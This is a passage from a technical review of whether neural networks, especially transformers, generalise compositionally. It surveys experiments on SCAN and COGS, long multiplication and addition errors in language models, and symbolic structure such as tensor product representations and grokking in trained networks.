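If invented grammars can make a network systematic, sufficiently varied ordinary training data might too. SCAN has only three other verbs that behave like "jump". Patel and others found in 2022 that networks learn to use "jump" in new combinations once the training data contain many more verbs. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) extends this idea from words to phrases. It defines a category's type diversity as the number of different ways to build its members. "A cat" and "a cat on a mat" are noun phrases built in two different ways, but adding "a cup on a table" doesn't increase the diversity because it is built like "a cat on a mat".

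The experiment used the COGS task in which phrases such as "a cat on a mat" appear only as objects in training and as subjects in the test. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it.

| Added to the training data | Accuracy on the new structure |
|---|---|
| Nothing new, but more sentences of the original kinds | 1.7% |
| Participial phrases in subjects ("a dog eating a bone") | 6.2% |
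| Participial phrases in objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% |
| Plural nouns | 69.3% |
| Verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

Adding 60% more sentences of the original kinds made no difference (top row), so the amount of data is not the explanation. Adding verb tenses, which introduce no new kind of noun phrase, brought a small gain, well within the variation between runs.

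Another comparison suggests why diversity helps. Using the original COGS format, Moisio and colleagues added participial phrases to both subjects and objects, and accuracy rose from 0% to 32%. When they added them only to subjects, accuracy was only 0.2%. In the second case, phrases like "a dog eating a bone" and "a cat on a mat" never appeared in the same position, so the training data gave little evidence that they were the same kind of phrase.

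They also trained transformers on 120 variants of SCAN, varying the number of verbs, verb phrases and larger structures while keeping the amount of data about the same. In all three categories, accuracy on a new member of the category rose from 0–3% to 60–90% as the number of other members grew. This counts against the common view that transformers find new structures inherently harder than new words. However, the networks sometimes needed dozens of verbs before they could use a new one reliably, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn had immediate generalisation in mind.

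Some researchers consider the structural tests unfair. Geiger and others proposed in 2019 that a fair training set should show each operation with every form of input that the operation will receive in the test. Moisio and colleagues reply that people easily understand a long subject whose structure they have never met. Their results make the dispute less important, because the network learned the tested combination even though they never added it to the training data.

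### Scale, coverage and hidden repeats

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) report a more general result about scale in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They started with a library of modules, each a table of weights. Each task defines a small network, formed by scaling a few modules and adding them together. The learner has to predict that network's output from an input and a description of the task. With 16 modules and up to three per task, ordinary networks predicted the outputs of tasks held out from training with an R² of 0.95 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect. This held for six ways of describing the task, including a sentence in English and a set of worked examples.

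Larger networks generalised better when they had enough training tasks, although they also had more capacity to memorise. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can approximate the whole family of tasks using a number of units that grows only linearly with the number of modules. A network that memorised the tasks one by one would have to grow exponentially with the number of modules per task. They did not establish when SGD is guaranteed to find the smaller solution. Their tasks also combine modules by adding them, which is simpler than grammar because the order doesn't matter and no module is nested inside another.

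The training tasks have to combine modules from across the library. If modules from one half never appear with modules from the other, different libraries can produce exactly the same training data, so no learner could determine how modules from the two halves combine. Accuracy also fell when some modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common.

More data of the same kind may therefore do little. In experiments on vision models, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that the diversity of the training data, not the amount, drove generalisation. Larger models don't always help either. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), Qiu and others found in 2022 that larger language models fine-tuned to translate sentences into logical forms did no better on new combinations than smaller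 ones, or did worse.

Some apparent successes may not involve composition. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply a sequence of functions to a string of six letters. Sorting the letters and then picking the most frequent one gives the same result as doing the steps in reverse. A model trained on one order can therefore answer questions about the other without combining the functions. Pruthi and colleagues call such sequences composition-equivalent.

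Pruthi and colleagues divided the sequences to control how many test sequences had an equivalent in the training set. Models trained only on final answers scored close to 0% when no test sequences had equivalents, and roughly 80% when all of them did. When the functions were random lookup tables, whose combinations have no equivalents, these models scored exactly 0% even on sequences of two functions. Models that also trained on the intermediate strings were nearly perfect on new sequences of the trained length. These models did worse when the test sequences were much longer or shorter, or when functions appeared in positions where they had been rare in training, which the researchers call a shift in module coverage.

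The effect also appears in a pretrained model. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B was much better at predicting a program's output if the fine-tuning data included other programs for the same function, but only slightly better if the function was new to it.

SCAN also contains equivalent commands, such as "walk after run" and "run and walk", which call for the same actions. These can't explain the good results on the random split, though, because accuracy was still about 93% when the training set contained only 4% of the commands, and very few test commands had an equivalent there.

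The zero scores on lookup tables are harder to interpret. Pruthi and colleagues used only six functions, whereas the transformers in the SCAN variants often needed dozens of examples of a type. But the models with intermediate strings succeeded, so six functions were enough when step supervision was available. The hard part is learning to do several lookups in a single pass, as with the two-step questions about Obama's wife.

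### What pattern matching can cover

Several theories predict that ordinary training should fail on new combinations. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, start from the idea that a network learns which fragments of its input are interchangeable. Suppose that, in the training data, "a b" and "c d" lead to the same answer whenever the rest of the input is the same. If the network then learns the answer for "a b g", it can infer the answer for "c d g". The coverage of a training set is all the inputs that such substitutions can reach. According to the principle, a learner relying only on substitutions can't generalise reliably beyond that coverage.

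One study tested transformers on a task with three input symbols. A random table turns the first two into a hidden result, and another random table combines this result with the third symbol to give the answer. The models learned a new input faster when the training data gave more evidence that its first two symbols could be swapped for another pair without changing the answer. Accuracy stayed at chance on inputs that such swaps could not link to a training example. The amount of training data needed grew at least as fast as the square of the number of possible symbols, and a model 20 times larger needed just as much.

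These results don't show a weakness specific to gradient descent. The test inputs outside the coverage used table entries that never appeared in training, and no learner can predict an unseen entry in a random table. Each table has one entry for every pair of symbols, so the data any learner needs grows at least as fast as the square of the number of symbols.

The principle also depends on substitution being the only way to generalise, but Chang and colleagues describe two others, including reusing the same operation in different positions. In SCAN, "jump" and "walk" produce different actions, so they are not interchangeable in the strict sense. Reaching 98% accuracy on "jump around right" therefore seems to require more than substitution.

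### Networks that can only add

A stricter limit applies to networks whose internal features stay fixed. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, studied models in which gradient descent trains only the last layer. Extremely wide networks can behave almost like this even when all their layers are trained. The theory assumes that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share. For an input with two components, z1 and z2, the output must then have the form

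f(z1, z2) = f1(z1) + f2(z2) + f12(z1, z2)

The last term is specific to each pair, so the model can fit any training data. For a pair not seen in training, this term is missing, and the model can only add the values of the two components. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity. With more than two components, the model can also add values for any smaller combinations it has seen.

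Addition is enough for some tasks, such as summing two numbers or deciding which of two items ranks higher, but not for deciding whether two items belong to the same group. Suppose A and B are in one group, C and D are in another, and the right output is +1 for "same" and −1 for "different". The outputs for (A, B) and (D, C) should add up to 2, and those for (A, C) and (D, B) should add up to −2. But if none of these pairs appeared in training, both sums equal f1(A) + f1(D) + f2(B) + f2(C), so no choice of values can be right for all four pairs.

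The model can learn any training set but still fails here, so this is a clean example of a failure of generalisation. Most networks in practice change their internal features during training, so the proof doesn't cover them. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that their theory predicted the behaviour of several kinds of deep image network, but they tested it on tasks that addition can solve. According to the theory, models can fail on such tasks by partly memorising the training combinations or by relying on misleading correlations between components.

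### Redundant cues

Yuanpeng Li first argued in *Gradient Descent Resists Compositionality* that gradient descent itself favours solutions that are not compositional, and summarised the argument in *Concepts, Properties and an Approach for Compositional Generalization* (2021). In a compositional solution, each part of the answer depends only on the matching part of the input. For example, the colour label for a yellow heart should depend on its colour and not on its shape. But gradient descent moves in the steepest direction, so it uses every cue that reduces the error, including redundant ones.

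A model with two weights illustrates the problem. It multiplies a colour input (+1 for yellow, −1 for red) by one weight and a shape input (+1 for moon, −1 for heart) by the other, and adds the results to predict the colour. If the training data contain only yellow moons and red hearts, the two inputs are always equal. Both weights start at 0, receive the same gradient and end at 0.5. For a yellow heart the output is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, halfway between the values for yellow and red. Adding a red moon to the training data solves the problem, because only a colour weight of 1 and a shape weight of 0 then fit all the examples.

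Diverse data can thus remove the redundancy this bias depends on, which fits the results of Moisio and colleagues. In deeper networks many solutions may still fit the data, but Li notes that a training penalty can cancel the bias. This method adds noise to the network's internal values and penalises large ones, so the network discards information it doesn't need. The random sampling in SGD has a similar but weaker effect. A bias that a better training signal removes doesn't meet the test for a fundamental limit.

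There is also a theoretical case for the opposite bias, towards compositional mappings. Ren and Sutherland, in *Understanding Simplicity Bias towards Compositional Mappings via Learning Dynamics*, show that these mappings have the shortest descriptions among one-to-one mappings, and argue that gradient descent usually favours simple solutions. However, *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* proves for a family of data sets that ordinary deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units, don't learn the systematic mapping even though they could represent it.

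Each view may hold for a different amount of variety in the training data. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) describes networks that each draw a single picture. People evolved some of them by selecting images they liked, and these networks had orderly internal parts. A network trained by SGD to draw the same picture produced almost the same image, but small changes to its weights distorted the image incoherently. Gradient descent didn't find an orderly solution, even though one existed. But training on a single picture does little to favour a solution with reusable parts, whereas in the experiments of Redhardt and colleagues, memorising required more resources with every additional combination.

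### Learning to combine, or learning again

If networks reuse what they have learned, they should need little extra data to combine familiar skills. Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, using a LLaMA model with 150 million weights, trained from scratch. In one task, the last two letters of each word identify the next word to visit, and the model has to output the neighbour of every word it visits. The model also trained on four subtasks, which included copying words and following the links from word to word.

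It learned all four subtasks, but the full task took about a million examples, roughly ten times as many as the subtasks needed altogether. Training on the subtasks didn't significantly reduce the number of examples needed compared with training on the full task alone. In three other tasks, including multiplying long numbers, the combination also generally needed more data than all of its parts together. By contrast, a simple search over 121 discrete settings learned the word task from a single example, though the researchers gave it the subtasks as finished building blocks.

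Thomm and colleagues also present a theorem that gradient descent can need vastly more data than an optimal learner. The proof embeds in the training data a search problem that no known algorithm can solve in polynomial time. An optimal learner with unlimited time can solve it, but every practical learner would struggle, so the limitation isn't specific to gradient descent.

The experiment is better evidence than the theorem, but one of the four subtasks points to a narrower problem. In this subtask, the model does the full task but writes down each word it visits as well as that word's neighbour. LLaMA learned this version with at most about a tenth of the data it needed for the full task. It could combine finding the next word with reading off the neighbour when it wrote out both, and it needed the extra examples to learn to leave out the visited words.

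## Multiplying long numbers

Long multiplication became a standard test of language models in 2023. The method is simple enough for schoolchildren, a computer can check every answer, and there are about 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, too many for a small network to memorise.

### Why the middle digits are hard

We can multiply 47 by 36 one column at a time. For each column, we add the products of the digit pairs that belong to it, plus the carry from the column to its right. We write the last digit of this total in the answer and carry the rest to the next column.

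| Column | Products | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 = 45 | 4 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 1,692. Replacing 47 with 48 gives 1,728, so changing one input digit changes three of the four output digits.

With two four-digit numbers, the thousands column alone has four products, which involve all eight input digits. The carry into it can be as large as 26 and depends on six more products. A learner that computes everything except one of the column's four products can get the output digit right at most 27% of the time, because 27 of the 100 products of two digits end in 0 and no other ending is as common. A blind guess would be right 10% of the time. Partial progress therefore improves accuracy a little, unlike with parity.

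The first and last digits of the answer are easier. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their leading digits.

### The evidence of 2023

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represents each multiplication as a computation graph, where each intermediate value is a point with arrows leading to it from the values it depends on. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and ChatGPT 55%, and accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers and their graphs grew.

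They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products of small numbers. It became almost perfect on new products of the same sizes but failed on larger ones. Adding written steps to the training data did not fix this, and neither did training longer, for the equivalent of 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000.

Dziri and colleagues checked how often the complete calculation behind each intermediate value had appeared in the training data. It had appeared much more often for test problems that the model solved than for those it got wrong. They concluded that the models match fragments of calculations they have seen instead of applying a general method. But calculations with zeros or small digits may be both more common in the data and easier to do, which could also explain the correlation. Stronger evidence comes from four-digit by two-digit products, a size missing from the training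 data. In 82.3% of the cases where the final answer was correct, the written steps contained at least one error, so the model cannot have reached those answers simply by following its steps.

Dziri and colleagues accept that transformers can represent all the tasks they tested, so their results concern what training finds.

Gary Marcus (2023), in *"Math is hard" — if you are an LLM*, based his case on a different network, MathGLM, which had two billion weights and was trained on 50 million arithmetic examples. It got 85% of five-digit products right, compared with 5% for ChatGPT, but did steadily worse on longer numbers. A pocket calculator would get them all right. He concluded that such a model generalises by similarity to its training examples and never infers the multiplication algorithm, no matter how much data it gets.

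The falling accuracy shows that MathGLM had not learned a reliable method for numbers of every length. It leaves open what the network computes when it is right and whether a different kind of training would have worked better.

### One network, trained in two ways

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, compared two transformers, one that fails at multiplication and one that succeeds. Both had two layers and four attention heads, and both learned from the same 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, with all digits written starting with the units.

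Trained only on the answers, the network got about 81% of individual digits right but under 1% of whole products. Its accuracy had not changed after 60 passes through the data. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

The second network was first trained with the steps written out. For 12 × 34, these would be 48 + 360 (408), followed by the answer. With each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more symbols from the start of the steps, until the network had to give the answer directly. After 13 passes, it got all 1,000 test products right. So the two-layer network can represent the solution, and gradient descent can find it when the steps are removed gradually, as in the theorem for parity.

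Bai and colleagues worked out much of how the successful network does this. In the first layer, a head typically attends to one digit from each number and stores information about their product at the current position. The second layer later retrieves it. For the hundreds digit of the answer, for example, the network needs three products in that column:

- While it reads the units digit of the second number, first-layer heads attend to that digit and to the hundreds digit of the first number.
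- While it reads the hundreds digit of the second number, one head attends to the two tens digits, and another attends to the hundreds digit of the second number and the units digit of the first.
- When it is about to write the hundreds digit of the answer, second-layer heads attend to these earlier positions and collect the stored products, along with others that it needs for the carry.

Changing single input digits confirmed the difference between the networks. In the successful network, every input digit that should affect the middle digits of the answer did so, but in the other network some had no effect. The researchers could also read the column totals much more accurately from the successful network's internal state than from the other's.

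The successful network represents digits as combinations of waves. One wave repeats every two digits and separates even digits from odd ones. Another repeats every five and arranges each group in a pentagon. The two pentagons are parallel, and digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, sit at matching corners. A third wave repeats every ten digits. This code suits column arithmetic because waves wrap around, so totals that end in the same digit, such as 9, 19 and 49, land on the same point, and that last digit is the one to write. The network trained only on answers showed no visible pattern of this kind.

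### Stuck on the middle digits

The network trained on answers first learned the units, the tens and the leading digit, and later the hundreds. It never learned the four digits from the thousands to the millions. Eventually only these four digits produced errors, and therefore gradients, but their error stopped falling. Bai and colleagues call this a local optimum, a solution that small changes to the weights cannot improve even though a much better one exists. To get a middle digit right, the network would have to learn to store several products, retrieve them and combine them with the carry, and learning any one of these steps alone brings little benefit.

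The evidence that this is a strict local optimum is incomplete. The researchers observed that the error levelled off, which would also happen in a nearly flat region that still slopes slightly downwards, as with parity. In either case, ordinary training stayed stuck there for as long as they ran it.

They then tested their diagnosis by adding a small extra loss. Just before the network writes each digit, two second-layer heads must also predict the total of that column, including the carry. For 47 × 36, these totals would be 42, 49, 16 and 1. The new loss is

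loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of (predicted total − true total)²

where λ sets the weight of the extra part. With this change the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without any written steps. It learned the outer digits first and then worked inwards. The totals reveal part of the method, so this is a form of step supervision, even though the network never writes the steps down.

The network that failed had the same architecture as the one that succeeded, but it lacked a training signal that would make it use that architecture to store intermediate results. The UChicago Data Science Institute, in an account of the work, instead attributes the failure to an architecture that cannot store and retrieve those results.

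### The same task in other formats

Two studies trained networks only on answers and did much better than Bai and colleagues by changing how the numbers were written. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer transformer with 124 million weights on 300,000 products of numbers with one to five digits. They tried padding all numbers with zeros to the same length, writing the product with the units digit first, and doing both.

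| Format | Four digits by four | Five digits by five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 1% |
| Product reversed | 28% | 2% |
| Zeros added | 73% | 59% |
| Both changes | 100% | 100% |

With both changes, a network trained on numbers of up to 15 digits was at least 99% accurate when multiplying numbers of up to 12 digits each, and 84% accurate when both had 15 digits. When the maximum was 20 digits, results for the longest numbers were poor.

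Bai and colleagues also reversed the digits, so reversal alone cannot account for the difference. Shen and colleagues had a larger network and more data, but the mix of lengths probably mattered too. With padding, 3 × 4271 becomes 0003 × 4271, which is an easy case of the same task as 5863 × 4271 because most of its digit products are zero. As with chains of links, a network can use the easy cases to learn parts of the method that the hard cases also require.

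A space between digits can have a similarly large effect. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on a million products of four-digit numbers, written from the leading digit down. Without spaces, a single run got 1% right. With a separate space token between digits, three runs got 78%, 80% and 89% right. The researchers suggest that a space gives the network a position used only to predict the next digit. But the spaces also give it more positions to compute in, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

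The network with spaces represents the carry as an angle on a ring. To test whether it uses this value, the researchers took pairs of problems with different carries into the thousands column but nearly always the same sum of products in that column. They copied the internal state at the space before the thousands digit from one problem to the other. In up to 84% of cases, the network then wrote the digit that the other carry would give. The test cannot show whether the copied state holds the carry alone or the column total, but both are intermediate results of long multiplication. The network's remaining errors were almost always off by one.

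Marcus's claim that a network never induces the algorithm therefore looks too strong for numbers of a fixed length. Wei (2026) answers the claim more directly for numbers of any length in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arguing that multiplication only seems to need distant information because people write it on a single line. If the products of all pairs of binary digits are laid out on a grid, every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 weights learned this step from numbers of two to six bits. Applied repeatedly, it got every tested product right, up to 4,096 bits.

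People supplied much of this solution. The grid came with the digit products already filled in, training provided the correct state after each step, and the program rounded every value to a whole number between steps. A transformer learned the single step perfectly on the same grid but failed when it had to repeat the step on larger grids.

Scale also helped. Bai and colleagues cite the two-billion-weight model from the same 2023 work that Marcus discussed, and report that its accuracy levelled off at about 95% on four-digit multiplication. That is far above the 1% their own 12-layer network reached, but still not reliable.

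### How current models do

Small language models still multiply badly when they can't write out the steps. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 products, allowing at most ten tokens for each answer. The models got between 25% and 61% right. Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of the products of two three-digit numbers right, but its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When its tens digit was wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. This would fit a code for numbers with a separate wave for even and odd, but the Llama and Gemma models in the test showed no such pattern.

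Accuracy falls quickly as the amount of calculation grows. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) measures the amount of calculation as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits, which gives 16 for 47 × 36 and 100 for two five-digit numbers without zeros. Above 100, accuracy was often close to zero for the tested models, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy declined in the same way when the numbers came as images or speech, although the models read over 99% of them correctly.

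The largest models now do much better. In a June 2026 update to *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by the GitHub user sanand0 (2025), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 correctly calculated seven products, five times each. The largest was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. No model had solved this problem in May 2025, but the earlier test compared answers with a rounded value, so it could have marked a correct answer as wrong. The pattern in the digits also makes this product likely to appear in training data.

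The best controlled test of 2026 is in *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026). It uses 220 problems fixed in advance, with 20 at each length. The problems are sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. Each model got the same prompt and could write up to 32,768 tokens.

| Model | Correct out of 220 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 207 |
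| Five open-weight models | 149 to 199 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 121 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, without written steps | 23 |

The first three models got every product right, including products of two 20-digit numbers, and made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. The five open-weight models mostly failed because they ran out of tokens. Writing out the steps did not help the smallest model, which solved only 3 problems that way, so a model must be able to carry out the steps before it can benefit from writing them.

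### Shifted numbers and missed carries

Models now fail on sums and not on products, but the sums in Mohsenvand's test are up to 50 times as long. Mistakes in addition are also easier to trace. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add two numbers of equal length, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. They asked for just the answer, and other prompts did not give significantly better results. All the models became less accurate on longer numbers, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, which still made some mistakes when it did not use the code or when it miscopied the result.

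Most errors were of two kinds. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted. For 555,555 + 123,456, shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry a 1 from a column that adds up to 10. These two kinds accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

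Misalignments seem to depend partly on how models split numbers into tokens. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so a seven-digit number becomes two groups of three and a single digit. It was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group. Models that treat each digit as a token did not show this pattern, though they tended to make more misalignments overall.

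Close carries are difficult because the model writes the leading digit first. The first digit of 4,726 + 3,275 is 8 rather than 7 only because the units add up to 11 and the tens and hundreds, which each add up to 9, pass the carry along. Errors on close carries looked mostly random and independent of each other. About a fifth of all columns add up to 9 or 10, so a 75-digit sum has about 15 places where the model could make such an error. A system that couldn't carry at all would fail far more often, so these errors suggest that the model uses a method that mostly works but executes it imperfectly.

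All the models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. The three strongest models in Mohsenvand's test made no errors on the shorter sums, so their errors now appear only at lengths of hundreds of digits.

### What kind of limit this was

For four-digit numbers, the training examples contained enough information, but the network had difficulty learning from them. A product of two four-digit numbers is a weighted sum of 16 digit products, with powers of ten as the weights, so linear regression on those digit products could recover the weights from 16 suitable examples. But regression requires someone to choose the digit products in advance, while the network has to discover which quantities to add. Gradient descent failed to discover them from one kind of training data but succeeded with written steps, an extra loss, or a better format. The limit therefore applied to that way of training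 and does not meet the test for a fundamental one.

The strongest models don't reliably execute multiplication on numbers with hundreds of digits, and testing on more examples can never rule out an error on the next one. Mohsenvand's system, Sketchpad, avoids this problem by restricting the network's input. A small vision-language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, takes three cells of a worksheet at a time as input and outputs a digit, any carry and the next operation. A program writes these down and moves to the next cells. There are only 2,446 possible inputs, and nothing else passes between steps, so a network that handles every input correctly will be right on numbers of any length. Mohsenvand proved this in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and also proved that no finite set of tests can give the same guarantee if each step can read the earlier ones, as in a chain of thought.

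The original model handled 12 of the 2,446 views correctly. After gradient descent trained a small set of added weights, the model handled all 2,446 correctly and solved all 220 problems. The surrounding program lays out the numbers and controls where the model looks, but the model computes every digit of the answer.

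## Symbolic structure found inside trained networks

The network that learned four-digit multiplication stored products of digits and retrieved them later, much as a person does on paper. If gradient descent often produces mechanisms that work like symbols, that would be direct evidence against the claim that it cannot.

The question of whether trained networks contain symbolic structure covers three separate claims: that a symbolic description fits a network's internal states, that the network relies on the structure described, and that it handles new combinations as a symbolic system would. A description can fit even if the network doesn't use the structure, and a network that relies on the structure for familiar inputs can still fail on new combinations.

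### Binding words to positions

A network stores a sentence as one or more vectors, which are lists of numbers. If it just added up a vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same total. In 1987, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product representations, which avoid this by combining each item (the filler) with its position (the role) before adding.

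Leaving out the verb, let "cats" be (2, 1), "dogs" be (0, 3), the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role be (1, −1). To bind a filler to a role, we multiply each number in the filler by each number in the role, which gives a two-by-two grid.

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| cats as subject | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| dogs as object | 0, 0 | 3, −3 |
| Sum | 2, 2 | 4, −2 |

To find the subject, we multiply each row of the sum by the subject role entry by entry, add the products, and divide by 2, the squared length of the role vector. The top row gives (2 + 2)/2 = 2 and the bottom row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1, so the subject is (2, 1), or "cats". The same steps with the object role give (2 − 2)/2 = 0 and (4 + 2)/2 = 3, so the object is (0, 3), or "dogs". If the words swapped places, the rows of the sum would be (2, −2) and (4, 2), so the two sentences have different representations. A similar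 method recovers the words exactly whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

"Cats" has the same vector in both positions. Fodor and Pylyshyn had seen no reason to expect this of a network.

### Replacing internal states with an equation

Smolensky's proposal was a way to design networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks arrive at the same scheme through training. Their method, DISCOVER, starts with a trained network that encodes its input as a vector E and then produces an answer from E. The researchers decide what the fillers and roles are. They then fit a vector to each filler and role, along with a matrix W and a vector b, so that the following expression comes as close as possible to E:

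W(f1 ⊗ r1 + f2 ⊗ r2 + …) + b

Here ⊗ is the multiplication in the example, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. Finally, the researchers replace E with the value of this expression and check whether the network still gives the right answer.

The first tests of this used small networks of four designs, trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. With roles that gave each letter's position from both ends, the networks still got over 99% of lists entirely right in 11 of the 12 combinations of design and task, and 97.3% in the other. A description that ignored order did badly except for networks trained to sort the letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter. Defining roles by a letter's neighbours gave worse results despite using 729 roles instead of 21, so the success did not come from having more adjustable parameters.

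They then applied the method to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b. The six tasks were short arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of Python code, and three ways of rewriting English sentences. The researchers replaced the model's states for the whole problem, at every layer. On average, accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points, with the largest drop in arithmetic. The best results needed task-specific roles, such as "adjective of the object", and each word's state also had to include the earlier words.

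A good fit means little if the description is flexible enough. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. The tensor product formula is much more restrictive. For example, it fit the list-reversing networks poorly when the roles counted positions only from the left. But the formula describes only how GPT-OSS stores a problem, and McCoy and colleagues leave open how the model works out the answer from those stored states.

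### Editing one part of a sentence

If a network relies on this structure, changing one term should change the network's behaviour predictably. For the list Q, M, Z, the researchers subtracted the term for Z in third place and added the term for U in third place. The small networks then almost always behaved as if the list had been Q, M, U.

McCoy and colleagues also edited GPT-OSS's states. Changing the 3 to an 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject worked 98.0% of the time, and moving a relative clause, which also required changing a verb from singular to plural, worked 95.8%. Edits that followed word order but ignored sentence structure mostly failed. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%, which is strong evidence that the model relies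 on the structure.

The researchers take the remaining failures as a sign that the model is only approximately symbolic. In another experiment, they trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's state at the final full stop. This network got 71% right from the real states but 96% from their tensor product versions, although they had trained it only on the real ones. They conclude that the real states are noisy versions of a symbolic structure.

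### Orderly codes and new combinations

A network could still have unrelated codes for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". To check, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without some pairs, such as C in third place, and then tested it on lists containing them. If the codes were unrelated, the formula would place the affected letters at random, getting three of them right one time in six. It did much better than that for nearly all the networks, though not for GPT-OSS's arithmetic.

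Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found similar structure in a network trained on the board game Othello. The network represents the board by combining a vector for each square with a vector for each colour.

Neither result shows that networks generalise to new combinations. McCoy and colleagues left the pairs out when fitting the formula, but the networks had already trained on them. Networks often fail on pairs they have not trained on, as with "hedgehog" in the COGS test.

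McCoy and colleagues use word2vec, an early system that learns one vector per word, to explain how an orderly code can coexist with such failures. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". But each vector is a separate entry in a table, so if "queen" had been missing from the training text, training would not have moved its vector to the right place. Other networks may likewise develop an orderly code only for combinations they have seen.

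An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, tested whether structure in a model's internal states is linked to generalisation. They trained small transformers on commands like those in SCAN and measured how well the states for the parts of a phrase predict the state for the whole. When they varied the number of meaningless words in the training data, this measure accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on new combinations. Adding the prediction error to the training loss also improved accuracy. However, the added loss defines a phrase's state as the average of its two parts' states, so plain averaging would predict it perfectly, and it is unclear what kind of structure the loss rewards.

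### From a table to a rotation

Modular addition is the clearest case of a network learning an exact method. Its numbers wrap around as on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2 because turning 270° and then 150° ends at 60°. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted the training pairs but did poorly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to almost 100%. This late rise, called grokking, also occurred with two-step combinations of invented facts.

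The researchers then worked out the method. The network represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It combines the two inputs using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

and scores each possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

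The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. With a single wave, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The network adds the scores from five waves, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

When the researchers removed these five waves from the network, its accuracy fell to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. The network therefore relies on this method, which gives the right answer even for pairs that were not in its training data. But the method covers only the 113 numbers the network was built for, and training does not always produce it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier researchers obtained different circuits by changing the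 training settings.

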